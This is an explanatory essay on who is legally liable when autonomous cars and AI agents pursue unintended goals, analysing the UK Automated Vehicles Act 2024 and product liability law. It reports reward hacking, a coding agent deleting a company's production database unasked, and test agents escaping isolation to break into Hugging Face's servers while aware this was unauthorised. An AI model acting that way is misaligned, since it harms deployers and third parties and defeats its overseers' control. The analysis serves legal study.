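# Legal responsibility when an autonomous product pursues unintended goals

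## Unintended goals and the ways law assigns responsibility

Autonomous products act without step-by-step human direction. They include driverless cars and AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over many steps. When one of these products injures someone or destroys something, courts and regulators look for a person or company to hold responsible. Usually several could be: the developer, which built or trained the system; the deployer, the business that put it to work and set its permissions; and the user, who gave it its task or was riding in it. Suppliers of other equipment may also be responsible.

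AI has no legal personality in English law, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, in its summary of a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English private law applies to new technology. So nobody can sue an AI system or collect damages from it.

The law has four main ways to choose who is responsible among the remaining people and companies. A statute can name one company in advance, as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does for self-driving vehicles. Courts can hold the producer liable for a defective product, or they can hold liable whoever failed to take reasonable care. A company can also be liable for whatever its agent does, even if the victim cannot show a defect or carelessness. All four are hardest to apply when a product works but causes harm by pursuing an unintended goal, which is an aim that its developer, deployer and user did not choose.

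### Malfunction, misuse and unintended goals

A malfunction is a failure to work as built, as when ice covers a driverless car's camera and the car does not register a cyclist. A chatbot's wrong answers are similar to malfunctions. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) recounts that MyCity, a chatbot New York City set up to help people run businesses, told owners they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that incorrect advice, but it served no hidden aim either.

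Misuse is harm that a person orders, as when someone tells a coding agent to break into a rival's server and the agent does it. The main wrongdoer is easy to identify, and the remaining question is whether the developer should have made the order harder to carry out.

When a product causes harm by pursuing an unintended goal, nothing has broken and nobody has ordered the harm. The software plans competently, which is part of the problem, because a less capable system would have failed to find the harmful shortcut. "Goal" here describes a pattern in behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness. A car has the goal of short trips if it keeps finding ways to shorten them as conditions change, including ways its developer would have forbidden.

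The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It separates misuse from misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and from mistakes, in which the system causes harm without realising it. But misalignment in this sense depends on what the system knew, which would be difficult to prove in court. An unintended goal requires only that the behaviour serve an aim nobody chose, so a car that runs red lights to save time has one whether or not anything inside it represents the act as forbidden.

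### How a measurable target produces the wrong aim

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a scoring program gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make whatever behavior preceded a high reward more likely. The program has to score something measurable, such as minutes, collisions or tests passed, so a developer who wants a car to "drive well" must choose measures that stand in for that goal. These measures usually agree with what the developer wants, but when they don't, training still reinforces the behavior that scores well.

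Suppose a developer scores simulated car trips by deducting 1 point for each minute of travel, 10 points for each recorded red-light violation, and 1,000 points for a collision. The simulator records a violation only when the car enters the junction more than half a second after the light turns red. A car that stops at the light waits a minute and loses 1 point. A car that enters within the half second loses nothing for the violation, and if doing so causes a collision once in 10,000 crossings, the expected loss is 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 points. Running the light therefore scores 0.9 points better on average than stopping. Over enough simulated trips, training strengthens the habit of running lights, even though the developer penalised red-light violations and heavily penalised collisions, and the code contains no rule instructing the car to run them.

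Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a game-playing agent from about a decade ago that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing its boat race. It also describes a newer case, in which OpenAI gave an agent in training the task of recreating a software package. The agent got hold of the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

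That reward matters more than the single act of cheating because it makes similar acts more likely later. OpenAI found that complicated cheating of this kind became more frequent during a training run that fed into the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, says that agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or did not work. OpenAI says only that this training "may have contributed" to what happened later. That caution is fair, since a rising rate of cheating during training does not prove that the training caused a particular act weeks or months later. A claimant in court would have the same difficulty proving causation.

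### Three legal routes, and some terms

A harmful event can lead to a compensation claim, a regulatory sanction, a criminal charge, or any combination of them.

In a compensation claim, the victim sues for money. In an English court, the victim must show that their version is more likely than not to be true (the "balance of probabilities"). A public authority can impose regulatory sanctions without waiting for a victim to sue. It may fine a company, or restrict or withdraw its licence. Public authorities can also sue. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in under a state law on unfair and unlawful business practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

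Criminal liability is the hardest kind to apply to an autonomous system. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and most serious offences require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. The UK's basic hacking offence, in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, requires the defendant to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised. If software breaks in, there may be no person who had that intention or knowledge. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has a separate heading for this "mental element".

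Fault means that the defendant did something blameworthy, either by intending the harm or by taking too little care (negligence). Under strict liability, even a careful defendant may have to pay, although the victim may still have to prove something else, such as a defect in a product.

Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for another's wrong because of their relationship, such as that between an employer and an employee. Causation is the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. English courts generally ask whether the harm would have happened without that conduct, and then whether the connection is close enough to count in law. Strict liability still requires causation, so a company that is liable without fault can defend itself by showing that something else caused the damage.

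### The driverless car that runs late signals

In the first test case, which is hypothetical, a developer trains a driverless car on a score like the one above, and a ride company puts the car on the road. The car has learned to enter junctions just after the signal turns red, because this shortens its trips. For months this results only in repeated traffic offences that nobody notices. Then the car hits a pedestrian.

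The car's cameras detected the light and the pedestrian, its brakes worked, and the logs contain no error. The passenger had asked to go home and had no control over how the car drove there. The developer wanted a car that obeys signals and believed it had built one. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of an unintended goal, because it involves no faulty part or bad instruction.

### The coding agent at PocketOS

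PocketOS is a small company that provides software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, it was using a coding agent for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system for testing changes safely. The agent was Cursor, a commercial programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what followed. The agent encountered a credential mismatch, meaning a digital key did not work, and tried to fix it "entirely on its own initiative" by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It found another key in an unrelated file and sent a single command. Nine seconds later, the production database, which held real customers' bookings, was gone, along with the backups in the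 same volume. According to Crane, both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules told the agent not to take such actions unasked.

The next morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane used a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The disruption had already happened when Railway restored everything that weekend from separate disaster backups, as both companies told Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*.

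Railway's account supports Crane's on the central fact. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote for the host that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and that the agent had treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing an unrelated problem. The two companies had opposing interests. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Railway's chief executive spoke of a "rogue customer AI". Their agreement on this point is therefore stronger evidence than either company's word alone.

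The "confession" in Crane's title is weaker evidence. When Crane asked the agent why it had done it, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, then listed the rules it had broken. A language model composes such an explanation after the event, and the explanation may not match the process that produced the act. If the explanation is accurate, the agent took up an aim that nobody had given it, to clear an obstacle by deleting things, and was also wrong about what it was deleting. Under the Google DeepMind definitions, that second problem looks more like a mistake than misalignment. A lawyer for any of the companies would have reason to emphasize whichever problem helped the client's case.

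### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet, but some of them got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

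Accounts of the attack give slightly different dates, depending on what they count as its start. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, uses Hugging Face's own timeline and dates the attack from 9 to 13 July. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the start of the attack on Hugging Face at 11 July in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's chronology explains most of the difference. On 9 July the agents reached an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company, Modal, and they later used that application as a base.

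Hugging Face publicly disclosed the activity on 16 July without knowing whose agents were involved. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff connected the activity with their own test, and they said so publicly the next day.

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a channel OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. According to the company's later report, most of these events produced no result.

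Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. According to Axios's account of OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into accounts on four other services and into parts of OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. The harm was serious, though a human intruder with the same access could have done far worse. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and that it had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

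The agents' motives are less settled. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. In METR's view, many of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Their tasks were impossible to complete as designed, and although they worked out within hours how to produce the hidden data anyway, they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. In its August account, OpenAI still lists looking up solutions as a primary motive, but agrees that many agents kept going for days after they had the answer because of this belief about the scorer.

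The belief was false. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

METR's account of the agents' motive deserves more weight. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI did not pay them. But they depended on OpenAI for access and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. The difference between the two accounts matters little legally, because passing a test by forbidden means is an unintended goal under either.

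In the transcripts, unlike in the PocketOS case, one agent wrote of the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized," and then continued. Other agents saw what was happening and declined to join. If an employee had written the first agent's words and continued, a prosecutor would have good evidence of knowledge, but nobody at OpenAI wrote them.

### Why these cases strain the law

The roles of developer, deployer and user fall differently in each case.

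| Case | Developer | Deployer | User | Who suffered the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | The company that trained it | The ride company | The passenger | A pedestrian |
| PocketOS | Anthropic (model) and Cursor (agent) | PocketOS | PocketOS | PocketOS and its rental customers |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's testers | Hugging Face, and account holders elsewhere |

In the PocketOS case, the business that set the agent to work was also its first victim, and Railway, whose system carried out the deletion, fits none of the three roles. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI fills all three, and the main victim had no part in the test. That makes it much easier to identify whom to sue, but it is not a reason why OpenAI should lose.

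The current system typically assigns responsibility to whoever caused the harm by a voluntary act or omission, as Pinsent Masons' lawyer said in discussing the taskforce's statement, but no person in these cases chose to run the light, delete the database or enter Hugging Face's servers. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the Law Commission's warning about situations in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does (a legal person here is an entity such as a company). Delegation makes responsibility even harder to assign. Jordi Weinstock, who lectures at Harvard Law School, told Farrar that one agent may spread a task across thousands of others, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

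A speaker quoted in the Law Gazette argued that in practice there is always "someone who has decided to deploy AI", that this decision is usually the real cause of the harm, and that the gap is more theoretical than real. The facts above support the first claim. A developer chose the car's scoring rule. PocketOS let an agent work where it could find a powerful key. OpenAI deliberately reduced safeguards in its test to measure the most its models could do.

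But deciding to run a system is not in itself a wrong, and the same speaker granted that a perfectly reasonable deployment may still lead to harm. The victim then needs another ground for making the decision-maker pay: an existing statutory duty, a defect, a lack of care, or a rule that whoever runs such a system is liable for the harm it causes.

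## Naming a responsible company in advance: the UK Automated Vehicles Act

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles who answers for a self-driving vehicle before it is used on the road. Every authorised vehicle must have a company that answers to the regulator for how it drives, so the regulator already knows which company to approach when a vehicle breaks a traffic rule.

The Act follows a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose joint report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), argued for it.

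### The case for naming a company

The Commissions argued that people find it harder to watch a task than to do it, and that they react badly to a sudden hazard once their minds have wandered from the road. If the law lets the person in the driving seat look away, they reasoned, it cannot then hold that person accountable for failing to notice something. The law firm DAC Beachcroft added in its response to the Commissions that the threat of prosecution would defeat the purpose of an automated car, because people would feel obliged to keep watching the road.

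Pursuing a company through the courts after each crash would be fairer to that person but slow, and criminal proceedings against businesses can be expensive, with uncertain results. The Commissions expected few individuals to bring product liability claims, which cost a great deal and often fail. They also feared that harsh penalties would encourage senior managers to hide mistakes. They preferred a "no-blame safety culture", in which the regulator and the company work out what went wrong and fix it. In an early consultation, 84 of 101 respondents agreed that a regulator should investigate self-driving vehicles that break traffic rules, and six disagreed.

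In the case of the driverless car that runs late signals, a court might spend years looking for a blameworthy person and find nobody. If a company has already been named as responsible, a regulator can skip that search and start dealing with the car's behavior.

The obvious complaint is that companies are treated too leniently. Courts often imprison drivers who kill, and the Commissions themselves warned of a "radical asymmetry" between the treatment of drivers and of companies. They responded by reserving criminal charges for companies that mislead the regulator or withhold safety information. That is reasonable if the purpose of punishment is to address dishonesty, but it probably won't persuade a bereaved family who think a death on the road calls for punishment whether a person or a machine was driving.

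### The self-driving test and the safety standard

To pass the test in section 1 of the Act, a vehicle must be designed or adapted so that one of its features will let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately. A car that needs a person to watch the road therefore fails the test, even if it drives well.

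Under the Act, a vehicle travels "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. So a car that will occasionally break a traffic rule can still pass. The Secretary of State for Transport decides what is acceptable and holds the Act's enforcement powers. The Commissions expected agencies of the Department for Transport to do this work in practice, and "the regulator" below means whichever of them is acting.

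When judging safety, the regulator must have particular regard to the statement of safety principles required by section 2. The statement aims to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make Britain's roads safer. A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or tired.

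Section 2 allows the government to demand more than this, but its consultation on the draft principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes a standard "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers. The government argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, that a draft United Nations regulation uses the same benchmark, and that a stricter British rule could delay vehicles that would save lives. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the benchmark too low for machines that never get tired. When the previous government proposed the benchmark, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

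The draft describes good driving behaviour in ten principles and sets no collision target. The first principle is that vehicles should obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road. Others cover hazards, weather, predictability and the safety of vulnerable road users. The government considered a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but thought early fleets would be too small to produce statistically significant results.

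Testing a car's behaviour is a better way to catch unintended goals than counting its collisions. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the car causes one collision in every 10,000 late entries. A trial with 500 late entries would have about a 95% chance of producing no collisions, so the car would look safe on a collision count. An examiner who checked whether it stopped at red lights could find the problem on the first day.

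But that depends on how the examiner measures a violation. The government expects to use evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The simulator that trained the car ignores the first half second of red. If the developer's evidence came from that simulator, it would show a car that almost never runs a light, and the regulator would miss the habit because of the same mistake that produced it.

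Sections 3 to 5 govern authorisation, which may cover a single vehicle or every vehicle of a type. An authorisation must identify the feature that drives the vehicle, how people turn it on and off, and the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes the test. For example, the regulator might authorise a car to drive itself only on motorways in dry weather. The authorisation must also class each feature as "user-in-charge" or "no-user-in-charge", depending on whether it needs a person in the vehicle who could take over. Regulations under section 5 can impose further requirements for obtaining and keeping an authorisation.

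### The entity, the operator and the user-in-charge

The authorised self-driving entity is the company responsible for the driving. The Commissions expected it to be a vehicle manufacturer, a software developer or a joint venture between them. Section 6 requires the government to ensure that each authorisation has such an entity at all times, and that the entity is of good repute, in good financial standing and competent to do the job. A public register records its name.

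The entity has "general responsibility" for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. This continuing duty matters a great deal for goals that emerge from training. If a dangerous habit comes to light two years after authorisation, the entity cannot defend itself by saying that the car met the standard when the regulator approved it.

Section 12 allows the government to create a second licensed role, the no-user-in-charge operator, for journeys without a responsible person in the vehicle. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. In the summary of their report, the Commissions pictured staff in a remote centre who would respond when a vehicle breaks down, has a collision or signals that it cannot handle a situation, but who would not have to watch the road. The same company can be both entity and operator.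 It is an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody able to control it unless an authorised feature is driving and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey.

A person in position to take control while the car drives itself is the user-in-charge. Under section 47, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. The protection also covers the moments after they take over. If the car turns the wrong way into a one-way street and the user takes the wheel too late to prevent a collision, they are safe from prosecution if they then drove as well as a careful and competent driver could.

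Section 48 removes the immunity in four situations:

- The car has issued a "transition demand", a warning to take over, and the time for doing so has run out. The user keeps the immunity if the offence results from the car's own failure to deal safely with the lack of a response.
- The user has left the car stopped or parked somewhere unlawful.
- The car has entered a road or area without payment of a toll or charge.
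- The car is driving itself outside its authorised locations and circumstances because the user deliberately interfered with its equipment, or knew that someone else had.

The last exception is deliberately narrow. French law protects drivers only if they followed the system's terms of use when switching it on, and the Commissions considered copying this rule. They decided against it because manufacturers could write ever longer terms to shift responsibility onto users. For example, if the terms forbade self-driving in heavy rain, the user would have to decide whether the rain was heavy or moderate. The Commissions thought the car should instead be designed not to drive itself in conditions it cannot handle.

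The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters that have little to do with steering and braking, such as insurance and children's seatbelts. But a user-in-charge would not be liable for the late signals in the test case. The passenger in that case would not be liable either, and was never a user-in-charge, having had no control over the driving.

### Judging the car as if a person had been driving

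Most traffic offences apply to drivers, so section 44(2) uses a legal fiction to cover vehicles that drive themselves. A vehicle commits a traffic infraction if, while an authorised feature is driving, it does anything that, with a person in control, would be an offence by that person or make someone liable to a penalty charge. The regulator applies this test to what the vehicle actually did, changing only the assumption about who was in control.

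Under section 44(3), "nothing can be proved about the mental state of the notional individual," as the Act calls this imaginary person. If an offence requires proof that the driver intended or knew something, the vehicle therefore cannot commit the corresponding infraction. The exclusion is limited, because some driving offences require no such proof. A driver who crosses the stop line on red commits an offence whether or not they saw the light, and speeding works the same way. Even for dangerous driving, courts compare the driving with that of a competent and careful driver, which does not require knowing what anyone was thinking.

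The assumption can also count against the vehicle. Drivers have to stop after an accident. Under *Harding v Price* (1948), a driver who can prove they did not know about an accident has a defence to the offence of failing to report it. If the same defence applies to a failure to stop, the imaginary driver could not use it, because nothing can be proved about their knowledge. A car that hit a cyclist, did not detect the impact and drove on would commit an infraction. This reading follows from the wording, but no court has tested it. It could matter in practice, since the Commissions noted that existing collision detectors may miss impacts with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

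The fiction is very useful when a car pursues unintended goals. To show that a car ran a red light, the regulator needs the car's position, the colour of the light and a record that the self-driving feature was on. Nobody has to establish whether the car "knew" that the light was red or "wanted" to save time, or whether those words apply to software at all.

However, the fiction only covers conduct that would be unlawful for a human driver. Suppose a car learns to shorten trips by cutting through quiet residential streets, always within the speed limit. Residents may hate it, and nobody chose that aim, but the car has committed no infraction. The regulator could act only if the car had breached some other requirement or no longer passed the self-driving test. The same fiction would also produce no infraction for an offence that depends on intent, such as hacking.

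### What the regulator can do

Once a vehicle has committed an infraction, the regulator has four main powers over the entity.

| Power | When it is available | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vary, suspend or withdraw authorisation (section 8) | After an infraction or a breach of authorisation requirements, or if the vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test | Limits or ends the vehicle's permission to drive itself |
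| Compliance notice (section 34) | After an infraction or a breach of requirements | Orders steps to make a repeat less likely |
| Redress notice (section 35) | After an infraction or breach that caused road users loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance | Orders the company to put things right or compensate people |
| Monetary penalty (section 36) | After an infraction or breach, or if the company ignores an earlier notice | Orders payment to the Secretary of State |

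The regulator can also suspend an authorisation, or change it temporarily, on suspicion alone while it investigates. Because an authorisation may cover a whole type of vehicle, a suspension can take an entire fleet of driverless cars off the road at once. The Commissions saw suspension and withdrawal as a last resort, but wanted the regulator to be able to suspend quickly in the most serious cases.

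None of these sanctions is automatic. The Commissions wanted the regulator to find out how and why an infraction happened, hear the company's side and choose a suitable response, with the heaviest penalties for companies that ignore a compliance notice. They did not want the company to simply receive a fine by post, as a human driver might receive a £130 fine for stopping in a box junction. The Act leaves the maximum penalty to regulations, which may link it to the company's turnover.

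The regulator cannot issue a compliance, redress or penalty notice to the entity for an infraction if it appears that the operator's failure to follow its licensing requirements "wholly caused" it. The word "wholly" makes this exception difficult to use. It might apply if a car missed a stop sign because the operator had failed to clean its camera. If a weakness in the software also contributed, the entity stays answerable. Section 8 contains no such exception, so the regulator can still suspend the authorisation when the operator alone was to blame. This may seem harsh to the entity, but it makes sense for a power that protects the public.

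### Applying the Act to the late signals

Suppose the driverless car's developer is its authorised self-driving entity and the ride company is its licensed operator. While its authorised feature is driving, the car enters a junction 0.3 seconds after the light turns red.

A person in control who did this would commit an offence, so the car has committed a traffic infraction. The half-second allowance in the developer's simulator makes no difference, because it was only part of the scoring program. It also doesn't matter that the car did this to save time, or that the developer had tried to train it to stop. The developer is answerable as soon as the car crosses the line, months before it hits anyone.

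The ride company might also have failed in some duty, perhaps because its staff ignored passengers' complaints about the car's driving. But the habit came from training, so the ride company's failure did not wholly cause the infraction, and the regulator can still issue its notices to the developer. It can also act separately against the ride company for breaching the requirements of its licence.

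Infractions are harder to find than to attribute. The Commissions expected most cases to begin in the ordinary way, with a camera recording the car and the police writing to its registered keeper. The keeper would reply that the car was driving itself, and the police would refer the matter to the regulator. The Commissions expected few companies to report themselves, at least at first, because a car may be unable to detect defects in its own programming. They also suspected that most infractions would come from missed signs and out-of-date maps.

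A learned habit is harder to spot than a map error, which produces repeated offences at one place. Late entries would be scattered over hundreds of junctions, many without cameras, and each police force might see only a few, so someone has to combine the reports. The Act requires the regulator to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to identify incidents that may call for enforcement. It also allows regulations that would require police forces and local authorities to report such incidents. Whether these arrangements would expose the habit before the crash depends on how well they work.

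Once the regulator has identified a pattern of infractions, the cause matters because the fix depends on it. The Act lets the regulator investigate "how or why" a vehicle committed an infraction, and a compliance notice can require the developer to prevent "similar" infractions in all the vehicles it is responsible for. The developer can update an old map, but if the scoring rule caused the infractions, it will probably have to change the score and retrain the car, or add a separate control that stops the car at red lights regardless of the trained software's output.

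A narrow repair could leave the unintended goal in place. If the developer keeps the original score but makes the simulator record every entry on red, a late entry loses the 10-point penalty plus an expected 0.1 points from collisions, while waiting loses 1 point, so the car will learn to stop. But each minute still loses a point, so any other shortcut that the simulator does not record will still raise the score. If it does not record small speeding violations, speeding offences will replace the red-light offences, because driving at 33 miles per hour in a 30 zone cuts a 20-minute trip to about 18.2 minutes and gains 1.8 points.

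The Act does not define "similar", so it is unclear whether speeding is similar to running a red light. The manoeuvres are different, but in this car they serve the same aim. A cautious regulator might still read the word narrowly. It could avoid the problem by changing the conditions of the authorisation, for example to require evidence that the car does not break the law to shorten trips. To do so, it would need to understand how the developer trained the car, and the Commissions accepted that the company will usually know far more about this than the regulator. They therefore recommended that, on technical matters, the regulator should specify the result and let the company choose the method. That is sensible, but it relies on the developer to diagnose its own mistake.

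After the collision, the regulator could suspend the authorisation immediately. It would also have good grounds to withdraw the authorisation, because a car that regularly runs red lights hardly has an "acceptably low risk" of committing an infraction. During a suspension, anyone who knowingly sent the car out with nobody able to control it would commit an offence. The developer could also face a penalty, but it would not be prosecuted simply because the car drove badly.

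### How much of this is in force

Most of this system is not yet operating. Under section 2, the regulator cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and the first statement needs the approval of both Houses of Parliament. In June 2026 the government was still consulting on its draft and said a consultation on the details of authorisation would follow. The government aims to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027. Meanwhile, developers can run trials and driverless pilots under separate permissions.

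Much of the Act's strength will depend on regulations, including those that set the requirements for entities, the duties of operators and the maximum penalty. A small maximum might not deter a large company. The government also suggests that the regulator could consult the draft principles when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a sanction. Principle 1, on obeying traffic law, would apply directly to the late signals.

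### Germany, California and France

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving also moves responsibility away from the person in the car, but gives part of the job to a human "technical supervisor". The supervisor can deactivate a driverless vehicle and approve manoeuvres when it needs help, but need not watch it constantly. The Commissions note that a German ordinance also requires the vehicle's holder, roughly its registered keeper, to check it thoroughly every 90 days and send the results to the federal motor transport authority. A technical supervisor would be no more likely than a British operator to catch the late signals, because a car that treats them as normal driving would raise no alert. A thorough periodic check might be more likely to catch them.

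Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars. Like the British infraction, the notice does not depend on there being a driver. The notices also create a record that might reveal a pattern of offences, but a notice itself carries no fine and does not require a repair.

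France makes the manufacturer pay the fine when its automated system commits an offence. This is simple and quick, and it avoids the discretion that the British regulator will have. But if the fine is small, a company can treat it as a running cost and not fix the car. The British compliance notice is the better tool for an unintended goal because it can require the company to change the car's behaviour, but it will only work better in practice if the regulator has the staff and expertise to use it.

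### Does any of this pay the pedestrian?

An injured pedestrian gains nothing directly from a compliance notice, and any monetary penalty goes to the government. A redress notice could help, because anyone entitled to money under it can recover that money as a debt. But the regulator decides whether to issue one, and the Act gives victims no right to require it. Redress notices also cover only harm to "users of roads", which may not include someone whose garden wall is destroyed by the car.

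The Commissions intended redress notices for harms too small and widespread for individual claims, such as delays to bus passengers when automated vehicles keep straying into bus lanes. They never meant the notices to compensate individual victims. Under a separate Act of 2018, when a self-driving vehicle injures someone, its insurer pays compensation without proof of fault. The objection is therefore a good one against the 2024 Act alone, but much weaker against the two Acts together. It would apply in full if a government copied the regulatory duties for another product but left out the insurance.

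An insurer that has paid the pedestrian can try to recover the money from anyone else who is liable, most obviously the developer. The Commissions thought a regulator's penalty would be "highly influential" in such a case, but it would not decide the outcome. An infraction establishes that the car broke a traffic rule, but to recover from the developer under product liability law, the insurer must show that the car was defective.

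## Holding the producer liable for a defective product

Product liability does not depend on a regulator or authorisation, so it can apply to products such as coding agents, which have no equivalent of the Automated Vehicles Act. Because liability is strict, the claimant does not have to identify an engineer who made a careless choice, but must show that the product was defective. It is not obvious that a product working competently towards the wrong aim is defective.

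### Why the producer should pay

A developer that must pay for the injuries its product causes has a reason to test it more thoroughly before release and to add any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that courts look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most easily prevent the harm. For the driverless car, that is the developer, which wrote the scoring rule and the simulator and, unlike the passenger or the pedestrian, can change them.

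The producer can also spread the cost. If a pedestrian's injuries cost £2 million and the developer sells 20,000 cars, adding £100 to the price of each car covers the claim. Insurance weakens this argument because it spreads losses too, and in Great Britain the car's insurer pays the pedestrian whether or not the car was defective. But insurance alone gives the developer less reason to fix the score than producer liability does.

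Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, also argues that product law has absorbed new technologies before. In the 19th century, American victims could generally sue a manufacturer only if they had a contract with it. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) ended that rule for a car with a bad wheel, and its reasoning opened the way for injured drivers and pedestrians to sue the manufacturer for carelessness. Mass production then led courts to drop the need to prove carelessness, since a customer could hardly investigate what had gone wrong on a distant assembly line. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly that general legal principles coped with earlier inventions, and that statutes aimed at one technology tend to favour established companies and go out of date.

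Courts have adapted liability law before, which is encouraging, but they did so slowly. Roger Traynor, an American judge, argued for strict liability in 1944, but it became widespread only in the 1960s. AI agents have gone from novelty to routine business tool in a small fraction of that time.

Lawsuits may also reveal information that regulators lack. Sharkey compares AI with medicines, whose rarer dangers appear only after many people have taken them. The US drug regulator has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, so the threat of lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to keep looking for these dangers. The same threat could push a car developer to check its fleet for problems that appear late, but it could also discourage the developer from recording what it finds. This concern led the British Law Commissions to prefer a no-blame system for self-driving vehicles.

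### The rules in Europe, Britain and the United States

The newest rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. They cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old directive covers only products supplied before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that date. A correction in May 2026 changed the date in the new directive to 8 December.

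A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many governments are late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve other states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany has since finished too, bringing the total to at least four of the 27 states. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the German parliament passed an act on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria's draft had not formally reached parliament as of 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim may have to sue under the older national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

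Britain still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act, partly because of the spread of software and AI. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland has to implement the new directive despite being outside the EU. The United Kingdom will therefore have two different product liability laws.

American product liability is mostly state law made by judges. Many judges draw on the Restatements of Torts, which are non-binding treatises that summarise the law. Under the Restatement (Third), from 1998, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and a warning defect if it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings.

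| | EU directive of 2024 | UK Act of 1987 | US Restatement (Third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a product | Movable items, including software | Goods and electricity | Tangible goods and things sufficiently like them |
| Main test of a defect | The safety the public is entitled to expect, or that the law requires | The safety people generally are entitled to expect | Departure from the intended design, or lack of a reasonable alternative design or warning |
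| If nobody could have discovered the defect | A defence, unless national law removes it | A defence | Usually no liability for design or warnings |
| Losses covered | Injury, property not used only for work, private data | Injury, private property if the damage exceeds £275 | Injury and damage to other property |

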